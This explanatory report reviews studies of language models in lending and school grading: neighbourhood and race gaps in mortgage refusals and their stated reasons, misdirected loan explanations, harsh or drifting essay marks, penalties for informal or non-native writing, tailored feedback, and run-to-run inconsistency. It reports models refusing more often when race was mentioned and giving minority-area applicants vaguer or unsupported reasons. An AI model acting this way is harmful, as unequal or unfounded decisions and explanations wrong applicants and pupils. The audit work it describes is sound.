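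They repeated the version with stated race on eight models available in April 2024, and two results show how approval rates can mislead. The larger Llama 3 model approved nearly everybody, so its approval rates showed no clear racial gap, but it suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, as did the other seven models. With up to ten attempts per applicant, Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly every white applicant but for only 74% of Black applicants. Its refusals often cited the mention of race. If a lender sent unanswered cases to a slower manual queue, most of the applicants left waiting would be Black.

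In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), Cook and Kazinnik ran a smaller experiment with 197 simulated mortgage applicants and five open models from July 2024. When the models saw only a credit score and a race, the results were erratic. One model charged Black applicants 97 basis points less than white ones, and another charged them 59 more. When the models also saw income, debts and loan details, all five charged Black applicants 5 to 32 basis points more. The rate changed with race in 17% to 42% of the applications, depending on the model. Replacing race with a university, either historically Black Howard or mostly white Brigham Young, reduced the average gaps to between 1 and 16 basis points. University is an imperfect cue for race, since Brigham Young also signals religion.

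### Real applications in two neighbourhoods

Neither experiment examined reasons for refusal, but *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) did, using applications that American lenders had refused in 2023. Lenders must report their reasons for such refusals using nine standard codes, including "collateral" (the value of the home that secures the loan), "credit history" and "other", so the researchers could compare the models' reasons with the lenders'.

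Every application came from a neighbourhood that was at least half Black, at least half Hispanic, or at least 30% Asian. For each one, the researchers looked in the same metropolitan area for a neighbourhood with a similar income level that was at least 70% white and less than 20% Hispanic. They then made a second version of the application, changing only the two lines that gave the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share. The applicant's income, debts, loan and down payment stayed the same. This produced 8,373 pairs from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas.

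Four small open models judged both versions at temperature zero. One of them, Llama-Open-Finance, is a version of Llama adapted for financial work. Each model saw every application under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 judgments:

- The *baseline* said nothing about fairness.
- The *soft* instruction told the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate.
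- The *explicit* instruction told it to use only the application's financial characteristics and to ignore the neighbourhood's composition.
- The *role* instruction made it a fair lending examiner and warned that letting neighbourhood demographics influence a decision would be illegal.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the minority-area version. Each figure is an average over 15 combinations of state and group, all weighted equally, even though one has 44 pairs and another has 1,690.

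| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Soft | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Explicit | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Role | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The largest baseline gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1 refused 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the white-area versions. Llama-3.1's gap was significant in all 15 combinations, while Mistral's was significant in only two and small in both. An auditor who checked only decisions would therefore have found little wrong with Mistral.

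### The same refusal with different reasons

To compare reasons, Agarwal and colleagues kept only the pairs in which a model had refused both versions. Mistral looked much worse in this comparison. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for refusing the minority-area version and 2.56 for the white-area version. It cited "other" in 51.3% of the minority-area refusals and 7.7% of the white-area ones. Mistral had refused only about 78 of these 373 applications in each version, so those percentages represent roughly 40 and 6 applications. That's a small group, but "other" was also significantly more common for minority-area versions in 10 of the remaining 14 combinations.

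All four models gave minority-area versions significantly more reasons in most combinations. Llama-3.1 cited collateral more often for these versions in 13 of the 15 combinations, although the ratio of the loan to the home's value was the same in both versions. Nothing in the application showed that homes in some areas hold their value less well, which could have justified the difference. The finance model more often cited the applicant's credit history, although the request contained no information about it.

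Qwen gave an average of 4.5 to 6 of the nine possible reasons. That is more than four, which is a sensible limit according to the commentary on Regulation B. An applicant who gets six reasons can hardly tell which one mattered. A reason of "Other" is worse, because it gives the applicant nothing to correct or dispute.

The models' reasons also matched the lenders' poorly. The researchers scored each match by dividing the number of reasons both gave by the number either gave. If a lender cited debt and collateral and the model cited debt, credit history and lack of cash, they shared one reason out of four, for a score of 0.25. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Some mismatch was inevitable because the lenders had seen credit reports and documents that the models had not. But three of the models usually matched the lender slightly less well on the minority-area version, which was the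 one the lender had judged, so the additional reasons were mostly not the lender's.

#### Instructions to be fair

Under the soft instruction, Qwen partly replaced specific reasons with the uninformative "other" for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois. It now gave the minority-area version fewer reasons, 4.39 against 5.21, but cited "other" in 68.1% of refusals against 41.7%.

Across the four models, "other" was significantly more common for the minority-area version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group at baseline. The number rose to 35 with the soft instruction and 29 with the role instruction, but fell to 15 with the explicit instruction. The explicit instruction also halved Llama-3.1's gap in refusals and removed most of Mistral's extra reasons. It is an exception, in Agarwal and colleagues' detailed results, to their conclusion that fairness instructions make the models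 vaguer about minority-area applicants.

Telling a model exactly which information to ignore may therefore work better than a general appeal to fairness or the law. It still didn't fully solve the problem, because Llama-3.1 began to cite credit history more often for minority-area versions in 10 combinations. Bowen and colleagues had more success with GPT-4 Turbo, where adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. A reminder of the lending laws helped less.

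### What the mortgage audit can't show

The request stated the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage. Few lenders would include that figure in a prompt, and those that do can delete it. An address is a weaker signal, and the small effect of city names on GPT-4 Turbo suggests that the gaps would shrink if the models had to infer the neighbourhood's composition. The audit is better evidence of how these models respond to an explicit demographic figure than of how they treat an ordinary application.

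The requests also contained no credit score, savings or employment history. Without this information, a model may give the neighbourhood more weight. Cook and Kazinnik saw the most erratic gaps when their models had the least financial information.

Lenders had refused every application in the sample, so these were presumably weaker than average. Bowen's experiment found the widest gaps among weak applications, which means the figures probably overstate the gap in an ordinary pool. Every version also included a neighbourhood, so the results can't show whether the models penalised minority areas or favoured white ones.

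The neighbourhood's relative income could also differ slightly between the two versions, since the researchers accepted matches within 10%, and this difference might account for part of a gap. It seems unlikely to explain 20 points, but a third version that changed only the minority share would have settled the question.

All four models are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers sent every request in one fixed chat format that Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen weren't trained on, which may have made the fairness instructions in particular less effective. A lender that plans to use a large commercial model should apply the same method to that model rather than rely on these results.

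### Newer models and the direction of the gap

The gap in decisions looks different in recent models. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had 18 of them score an application for a $10,000 consumer loan from 0 to 100. The applicant's stated race, sex, age, citizenship and education varied while the finances stayed the same. On average, Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white ones (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.58), women scored 0.53 points higher than men, and a degree added 1.54 points. Fourteen models scored Black applicants higher than white ones, but Claude Sonnet 5 was among those that scored them lower.

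These gaps are small on a 100-point scale, and the average score was about 77. One point matters more when many applicants are near the lender's cutoff. The lending ratings in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment showed slight gaps in the same direction. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no racial gap in a mid-sized Google model's decisions on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, though traces of bias remained inside the model.

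Chupilkin used a single, fairly sound application, from someone with a steady job and no late payments in five years. The mortgage gaps Bowen found were largest for weak applicants, so this test can't show whether those gaps have disappeared or reversed. The models also returned only a number, so the experiment gives no information about their reasons.

### Explaining another system's refusal

Many lenders will leave the decision to a conventional scoring algorithm and use a language model only to explain it. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested this arrangement on data that included German loan applications from the 1970s. For each of 100 cases, five language models received the three factors that had most influenced the algorithm, and whether each counted for or against the applicant, and wrote the applicant an explanation.

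Some factors had affected the decision in the opposite direction from what one might expect. For instance, having no checking account had counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o-mini never described such cases correctly and presented the favourable factor as a reason for refusal. Across all the German applications, it got the direction right for 60.5% of factors, compared with 98.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a similar failure by a very small model, which reversed the direction of three of the four factors it was given, but the paper reports only that one case.

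Such errors can fall unevenly on men and women even if the model doesn't use sex as a factor. GPT-4o-mini tended to name the checking account as the main factor whether or not it was. The checking account was the main factor for 57% of men but only 38% of women, so the model named the right factor for 90% of men and 65% of women. A more accurate model would fix this, but hiding the applicant's sex would not. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-4.1 showed a significant difference in accuracy between men and women.

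Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the stronger models, showed another difference in a test with law school applicants. Of its explanations for non-white applicants, 38% included a reassurance that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. The explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with the reassurance covered fewer details of the application, so non-white applicants more often got less information about their own case. When Van den Bulck and colleagues withheld race and gender, the reassurances almost disappeared.

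### Comparing two refusals of the same application

An invented mortgage application shows how to find this kind of difference. The applicant earns $84,000 and wants to borrow $310,000. Debt payments would take 46% of income, and the loan would cover 95% of the home's value. The home is in an area with a minority population of 81% in version A and 12% in version B. Every other line is the same, and the model refuses both applications.

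| Reason given | Version A | Version B | Support in the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | Yes | Yes | Payments would take 46% of income |
| Collateral | Yes | Yes | The loan covers 95% of the home's value |
| Credit history | Yes | No | None |
| Other | Yes | No | Impossible to check |

A reader can cross out the two reasons that appear in both versions, then look for the line in the application that supports each remaining reason. No line mentions credit history, so the model must have guessed that one. "Other" can't be traced to any line. A reader can also check for missing reasons, since a model may drop a specific, useful one from version A, as Qwen did.

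The decision is the same in both versions, but the reasons have different consequences for the applicant. After reading version B, the applicant knows to pay off some debt or save for a larger down payment, whereas after reading version A, the same person may also spend months looking for a fault in a clean credit record.

One pair doesn't prove that the neighbourhood made the difference, because a rerun of version A might leave out "other". The tester should send each version several times and repeat the comparison with many applications. Suppose the model refuses both versions in 200 pairs. It cites "other" only for the minority area in 30 pairs, only for the white area in 8, and treats both versions alike in the remaining 162. If the neighbourhood made no difference, the 38 pairs that differ should split about evenly. The section on testing the whole system gives the formula for judging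 whether a split of 30 to 8 could be due to chance.

A memo has no codes to count, so someone has to read it. The reader shouldn't know which version a memo belongs to, and should mark each claim that the application doesn't support and each remark about the applicant's character. For example, the reader would mark "The borrower may struggle to manage money" but not "Payments would take 46% of income". The tester can then count the marks for each version, as with the codes.

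## Student grading: severity, background cues and writing style

Schools usually check an automatic grader by comparing its marks with teachers' marks on the same essays. The most common measure is a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A grader needs a high correlation to be useful, but it can have one and still fail most of the class, because correlation doesn't measure whether its marks are lower overall than the teachers'.

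### Two graders who rank pupils alike

Suppose two graders mark the same six essays out of 20, and the pass mark is 10.

| Pupil | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | 17 | 14 |
| Ben | 14 | 11 |
| Chloe | 12 | 9 |
| Dev | 11 | 8 |
| Ella | 10 | 7 |
| Finn | 7 | 4 |

Graders A and B put the pupils in the same order, and the correlation between their marks is exactly 1. But A fails one pupil and B fails four. The graders differ in *severity*, a consistent tendency to score higher or lower than a reference. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because it stays the same when a grader takes three marks off everyone.

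Graders can also differ in *halo*, the tendency to let an overall impression of an essay influence the separate marks for each skill. Suppose Dev deserves 5 out of 5 for argument and 2 out of 5 for grammar. A grader with a strong halo effect gives him 4 and 3. His total is still 7, but he no longer learns how much work his grammar needs.

### Similar correlations, very different marks

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured severity and halo in 12 models from four developers. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. It used 2,377 essays: 977 practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 school essays in English. The models marked each essay at least three times. Including side tests, the audit took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

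ENEM essays receive up to 1,000 points. The table shows how six of the models did on them.

| Model | Correlation with human marks | Average difference from human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 |
| Nova Pro | 0.51 | −63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | −101 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 |

All 12 correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school choosing by correlation would have seen little difference between the models. But the most lenient and harshest models were 219 points apart on the same essays. The model with the highest correlation was also one of the harshest.

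The human marks for the Portuguese essays came from websites where students submit practice work, and nobody recorded who the markers were. The audit therefore can't prove that scoring 189 points below them is too harsh. The 219-point spread between the models doesn't depend on the human marks.

The English essays allow a better comparison with people because two trained people had marked each one. The two people's average marks differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, depending on the set of essays, while those of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with one pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people on a measure that corrects for this. Every model was harsher than the people on all four sets.

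A school can't rely on these results alone to judge how severe a model will be, because the models' order from lenient to harsh can depend on how the marking instructions are worded. When Sunkavalli reworded the instructions, the order changed considerably in English but stayed nearly the same in Portuguese.

Sunkavalli leaves open whether models have a stronger halo effect than trained people. In the planned comparison they appeared to, but the models had marked Portuguese essays and the people had marked English ones. When Sunkavalli then had the models mark the same English essays as the people, skill by skill, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two people. Either way, schools can reduce the effect by asking for each skill's mark in a separate request, which roughly halved it across the six cheaper models.

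### A new version is a new grader

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer versions of several models on the Portuguese essays.

| Change of version | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school used Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn and Sonnet 4.6 in the spring, its pupils' average would fall by 133 points even if they wrote as well as before. The direction of the change is also unpredictable, since one Sonnet update made the marks more generous and the next made them much harsher. All the models ran on one hosting platform, and its software may have caused part of the change, so severity could also shift when the model's name stays the same.

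Keeping the same model is not a lasting solution, because a model can become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, before the model had marked any of the English essays for the main analysis.

### Anchoring the marks

A school can measure a model's severity and correct for it, a procedure called anchoring.

1. Choose 30 to 100 essays by the school's own pupils on the kind of task the model will mark, and include weak, average and strong ones.
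2. Have teachers mark them with the usual marking scheme, without seeing the model's marks.
3. Have the model mark the same essays, using the exact version and instructions that the school plans to use.
4. Subtract the teachers' average from the model's average. If the model averages 11.2 out of 20 and the teachers average 13.0, the model's offset is −1.8.
5. Correct every later mark by that amount, which here means adding 1.8.
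6. Test the corrected marks on other essays that teachers have marked.
7. Repeat the procedure whenever the model version, the instructions or the marking scheme changes.

The more the gap between model and teacher varies from essay to essay, the more essays the school needs. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2.5 marks, 30 essays are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.9 marks, and 100 essays to within about 0.5. In Sunkavalli's test, most of the benefit came from the first 10 essays, which reduced the typical error of a mark, averaged over the models, from 191 points to 167. The error was 162 points with 30 essays and 160 with 100.

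It takes even fewer essays to find out that a model is harsh. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open models with human markers on three large collections of essays. Typically, 5 to 10 essays were enough to establish that a model was too harsh or too lenient. But in one case, a model's offset from the human marks was so small that detecting it took 1,460 essays. So a school that finds no clear offset in 10 essays can't conclude that there is none.

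After an update, the school can start by having the old and new versions mark the same essays. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes in the table above. Detecting the 19-point change required about 100 essays. The section on testing the whole system covers routine monitoring.

### What anchoring leaves uncorrected

Sunkavalli tested anchoring with Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper models, using a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000. Before anchoring, 56% of all essays passed under the human marks but failed under the model's. Anchoring on 100 essays cut this share to 10% but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so the model still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Sunkavalli added this analysis after the preregistration, and it covers only one model and one pass mark. Sunkavalli concludes that none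 of the 12 models should decide alone who passes, even after anchoring.

Errors remain after anchoring because it moves every mark by the same amount, so a good essay that the model ranked below a poor one stays below it. Marking each essay several times doesn't help much either, because it makes the marks more consistent without bringing them closer to the teachers'.

A single offset also fails when a model is harsh on strong essays and generous to weak ones. On the Portuguese essays, the models gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the human markers had, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that the marker overrated, and any second marker would tend to mark those lower. Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by sorting them by one person's marks and comparing the models'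 marks with the other person's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, vanished in one and reversed in the last.

Where a school does find it, it can stretch the marks as well as shift them:

corrected mark = teachers' average + (model's mark − model's average) × (teachers' spread ÷ model's spread)

If the teachers' marks have a standard deviation of 3 and the model's have one of 2, then with the averages above, a 15 from the model becomes 13 + 3.8 × 1.5 = 18.7. The simple correction would give 16.8. In Sunkavalli's test, stretching the marks reduced the typical error only from 160 to 154 points, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

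The most serious gap is that correcting the average offset can leave some groups of pupils marked too high and others too low. Suppose a model marks native speakers 1.5 points too low and second-language writers 3 points too low, and a fifth of the pupils are second-language writers. The average offset is −1.8 points. Adding 1.8 points to every mark makes the school's overall average exactly right, but native speakers then get 0.3 points too many and second-language writers still get 1.2 too few. The school can find this out only by calculating the offset for each group separately, which requires enough essays from each. Sunkavalli couldn't do this because neither collection recorded the writers' backgrounds.

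There is some evidence that offsets differ between groups. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described a study in which researchers at the testing organisation ETS compared human marks with those of a ChatGPT model on more than 13,000 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. The model penalised Asian American pupils more than others. Because the essays differed from pupil to pupil, the comparison can't identify what the model was reacting to. Finding out would require an experiment that holds the essay constant.

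### The same essay from a different pupil

Warr, Oster and Isaac ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in 2023. They asked ChatGPT to mark identical writing and varied the description of the pupil who had supposedly written it. The descriptions gave the pupil's race, social class, or whether they went to a public or an elite private school. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of research on language models in education, the model was ChatGPT 3.5 and the imaginary pupils were in eighth grade, aged about 13 or 14.

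In *BAIS* (Mishra, 2023), pupils described as Black and as white got similar marks, and both got higher marks than a pupil with no description. But pupils from low-income families or public schools scored lower than affluent pupils at elite private schools. *Racist or just biased?* (Mishra, 2024) similarly reports that the word "Black" raised the mark and "inner-city school" lowered it. Mishra suspects that OpenAI had trained the model to be careful when a request mentions race openly, but cannot prove it.

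These results are mainly of historical interest because schools no longer use that model, but they are still relevant to designing tests for bias. A school that checks only stated race could miss a penalty attached to a proxy for race, such as a neighbourhood or type of school. Mishra adds that teachers would be unlikely to state a pupil's race, so cues inside the writing matter more.

One such cue is a pupil's taste in music. Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *genai is racist period*, gave five models a short passage about preparing to study, in which the pupil listened to either rap or classical music. Each model scored each version 50 times on a 100-point scale. The classical version averaged higher with all five models, but only by 0.1 to 2.2 points, and the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4 Turbo (78.96 against 77.22).

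A single passage is not enough to support the title. Rap is an uncertain sign of race, and a model might associate classical music with concentration. The penalty would be unjustified either way, because the pupil's choice of music had nothing to do with the quality of the writing.

### Informal and non-native writing

A reader can learn more about pupils' backgrounds from how they write than from an occasional reference to music. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models lower grades because of writing style when told to ignore it. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammatical mistakes, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, and tried to keep the content the same.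 An informal algebra answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

Two open models marked all 240 answers from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, style, informal language or non-standard English. The table shows how many points the essays lost despite those instructions.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
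| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 differences was significant, which could easily be chance. In that case, Qwen marked mathematics answers 0.40 points lower when they had non-native phrasing. A model can check that *x* = 4 whatever the wording around it, but has no comparable way to check whether an argument is convincing.

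The researchers assigned one human mark to each essay question rather than to each version, so they couldn't check whether a careful teacher would also have given the informal essays lower marks. Rewriting a formal argument in slang can make it vaguer, and a lower mark for a vaguer argument would be fair. This is less of a concern for the non-native versions, because errors such as a wrong article or preposition rarely affect the argument.

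Kucia and colleagues found a similar pattern in 6,482 essays by real learners of English, which human markers had scored from 1 to 5 on six aspects of writing. Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with the human markers, scored grammar 1.04 points lower than they did, and conventions such as spelling and punctuation 1.05 points lower. It scored cohesion, meaning how well the parts of a text connect, only 0.12 points lower. The researchers suggest that the model may have applied the standard of an ideal native speaker because the instructions didn't mention that the writers were learners.

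Giving the model the full marking scheme instead of only the names of the six aspects made it harsher on cohesion, where the gap grew to 0.55. On another collection, of essays by American pupils with a single overall mark from 1 to 6, the full scheme reduced the gap from −0.39 to −0.05. Longer instructions therefore don't guarantee fairer marks, and any change to them requires new anchoring.

### When should language cost marks?

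A deduction for language is fair only if the teacher set out to assess language. A French teacher should take marks off for wrong verb endings, but a history teacher whose marking scheme covers only evidence and argument should not deduct marks for language errors. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues described above, the models should not have deducted anything for style. In the other experiment, the marking scheme included grammar, so it was fair for Llama to deduct marks for the learners' mistakes, but it took off far more than the human markers did.

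Many marking schemes cover both language and content, so a model can penalize a pupil twice for the same mistakes. Suppose a history essay earns up to 15 marks for argument and 5 for language, and a model gives a second-language writer 10 and 2. A teacher corrects the English without changing the argument, and the model now gives 13 and 5. The original language penalty was legitimate, but the essay should not have lost the three extra marks for argument unless its English was so unclear that a reader couldn't follow the reasoning.

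A school can run this check on a few dozen essays. *Content vs. Form* (2026) takes a similar approach to the gap in marks between richer and poorer American pupils. It uses language models to rewrite essays in different styles, to separate what pupils write from how they write it. Someone has to read the rewritten essays, because a model asked to correct the English may also improve the argument.

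If the model does penalise pupils twice for poor language, the school can ask for the language and argument marks in separate requests, since a bad impression of the language can affect the argument mark. It can also submit the corrected version for the argument mark. When the marking scheme doesn't cover language, telling the model to ignore it is worth trying, but Jadhav and colleagues' results give a school good reason to check that the instruction works.

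### Earlier essays in the same conversation

When a teacher pastes one essay after another into the same chat, the earlier pupils' work becomes another irrelevant influence on the grades. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, measured this effect using graduate students' reports on software engineering papers. Grok 4.1 Fast, at temperature zero, graded 50 of the reports in three ways: each in a fresh conversation, all in one conversation in alphabetical order by file name, and all in one conversation in reverse order. The researchers repeated each method three times and averaged the grades.

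Grades in both long conversations differed significantly from those in fresh ones. The two alphabetical orders did not differ significantly in their overall grades, but they ranked the students differently. Agreement between their rankings was 0.53, where 1 means full agreement. Agreement between the rankings from alphabetical order and fresh conversations was only 0.37. Repeated grading of all 180 reports in fresh conversations produced agreement of at least 0.67, so chance alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

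The model also seemed to identify weak work better when it graded each report in a fresh conversation. Of the reports that teaching assistants had given a B or lower, 42% fell in the bottom fifth of the model's grades, compared with 33% and 25% in the long conversations. But these percentages apparently represent five, four and three reports out of 12, so they are weak evidence. Zhou and colleagues looked for a simple pattern in how the grades drifted and didn't find one, so a school couldn't correct the drift by adjusting every grade by the same amount.

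Warr and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT's marks depended on which pupils' work came earlier in the conversation. This is easy to fix by starting a new conversation for every essay and including the same instructions each time. If the model needs examples of good and bad work, the request for each pupil should contain the same ones.

### The same mark with different feedback

A model can give pupils the same mark but still treat them unequally in its feedback. In the experiment with rap and classical music, Claude 3 Opus gave the two versions almost the same mark, 80.84 and 80.96, but wrote simpler feedback to the rap listener. That feedback had a reading level of grade 8.3, compared with 9.2 for the classical listener, on a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Mishra and colleagues had asked for "highly personalized" feedback, which may have encouraged the model to guess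 what sort of pupil it was addressing.

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) is a larger study that examines feedback but not marks. Four models, the newest being Llama 3.3 70B, commented on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. The researchers submitted each essay with no information about the writer, then again with one sentence added, such as "The student is Black / African American" or a statement that the student was an English language learner. They looked for words that became more or less common in the feedback.

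Essays attributed to English learners got more comments on spelling, verbs and apostrophes, and fewer on evidence, reasoning and counterarguments. Essays attributed to Black pupils got more praise and more encouragement to write about personal experience, while those attributed to white pupils got more criticism of their evidence and structure. One comment advised a pupil described as Asian to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

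For each description, the researchers then counted how often its 20 most typical words appeared in the feedback. The share of these words rose from 4.9% to about 8.7% for English learners and from 1.0% to 2.9% for Black pupils. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had selected the words from the same feedback, so the words themselves are more informative than the percentages.

Some of this tailoring is defensible. The instructions asked for comments that would best meet the pupil's needs, and a teacher who mentions that a pupil is learning English may well want more help with grammar. But the essay and its mistakes were the same, and if grammar comments replace advice on the argument, the pupil loses the chance to improve it. Tailoring by race can't be defended this way, because a pupil's race has no bearing on what a particular essay needs. Extra praise can also do harm if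 it replaces criticism that would have helped. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models were reproducing the biases of human teachers, who sometimes soften their criticism of pupils from certain backgrounds.

When the researchers replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent. This resembles the hiring and mortgage experiments, in which names usually had less influence than a direct statement of race.

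Newer models also respond to gender. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 pupils' essays. Replacing male words in the essays with female ones, such as "he" with "she", changed every model's feedback more than the reverse. When the researchers instead stated the writer's gender and left the essay unchanged, only the GPT and Llama models responded. Feedback tended to be more controlling for supposed girls and to leave more choices to supposed boys.

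That study mainly measured how much the meaning of the feedback changed, which doesn't show whether the feedback got better or worse. A school can get a more useful answer by using the blind reading suggested for credit memos and having teachers also count how many comments address the argument and how many address spelling.

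## Consistency: the same person judged twice

The experiments so far changed something about the person or the request, but a simpler check is to repeat the same request unchanged. If a school submits the same essay twice, in fresh conversations with the same instructions, any difference between the two marks comes from the model or the computers that run it. A lender or recruiter can run the same check.

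### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of the variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each token. Setting the temperature to zero removes much of it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, this cut the share of choices that flipped between repeated trials from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At least two models besides those mentioned earlier don't offer this option. The setting has no effect on DeepSeek's reasoning model, according to company documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Han (2026) reports in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* that Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to zero.

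The variation that remains at temperature zero comes largely from rounding. A total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is handling in the same batch. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

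Thinking Machines sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worse in models that reason before answering, because a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

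Servers also save their work on the opening of a request and reuse it when another request begins the same way, such as when an employer sends the same job advertisement before every résumé. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with open models, sending one request at a time so that batching could not interfere. Repeated runs matched in every token when the server reused nothing, but with reuse the output could depend on what the server had processed earlier. The test mostly used long tasks with many steps, so the rates at which its outputs differed don't carry over to a single score.

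Engineers can prevent these differences. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. But the fix slowed the server, and one speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests this slowdown may be why operators mostly reserve such modes for debugging and verification.

The model itself may change over weeks or months. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists silent updates by the provider among the reasons researchers can't repeat their results. A dated version name is safer than one ending in "latest", which can start pointing to a new model without notice. If a verdict differs between March and June, only reruns on the same day can show how much of that difference chance alone would produce.

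### 435 exams, each marked four times

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark 435 handwritten geometry papers from a Belgian entrance exam for engineering students. The model went through each paper one question at a time and decided whether it met each of 28 criteria, and ordinary software added up the points. They repeated the whole procedure four times.

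Only 49.0% of the candidates got the same total every time. For 87.1% of papers, the highest and lowest totals were at most 2 points apart on a 40-point scale. But 23 candidates (5.3%) passed on some gradings and failed on others. Their average score was 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20.

The individual decisions were much steadier than the totals, with 97.07% staying the same in all four runs. But if each of a paper's 28 decisions independently has that chance of staying the same, all 28 will do so for only about 43% of papers (0.9707²⁸), which is close to what happened. Decisions changed most often on criteria for a written proof, where the model had to judge whether an argument was sufficient, and rarely on criteria about equations and coordinates.

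### How a reliability of .99 can hide disagreement

This marking was excellent by the usual statistic, the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, which was .991. The coefficient is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between papers rather than between runs. The marks had a standard deviation of about 8.5 points across candidates, while repeated marks of the same paper had one of about 0.8. Squaring these gives variances of about 72 and 0.64, so differences between runs contributed less than 1% of the variation.

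The coefficient is that high partly because the exam included very weak and very strong candidates. Among candidates near the pass mark, whose marks might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same noise would give a coefficient of 4 ÷ (4 + 0.64), or .86. A coefficient for the whole class is therefore a poor guide to consistency among the candidates whose result is in doubt.

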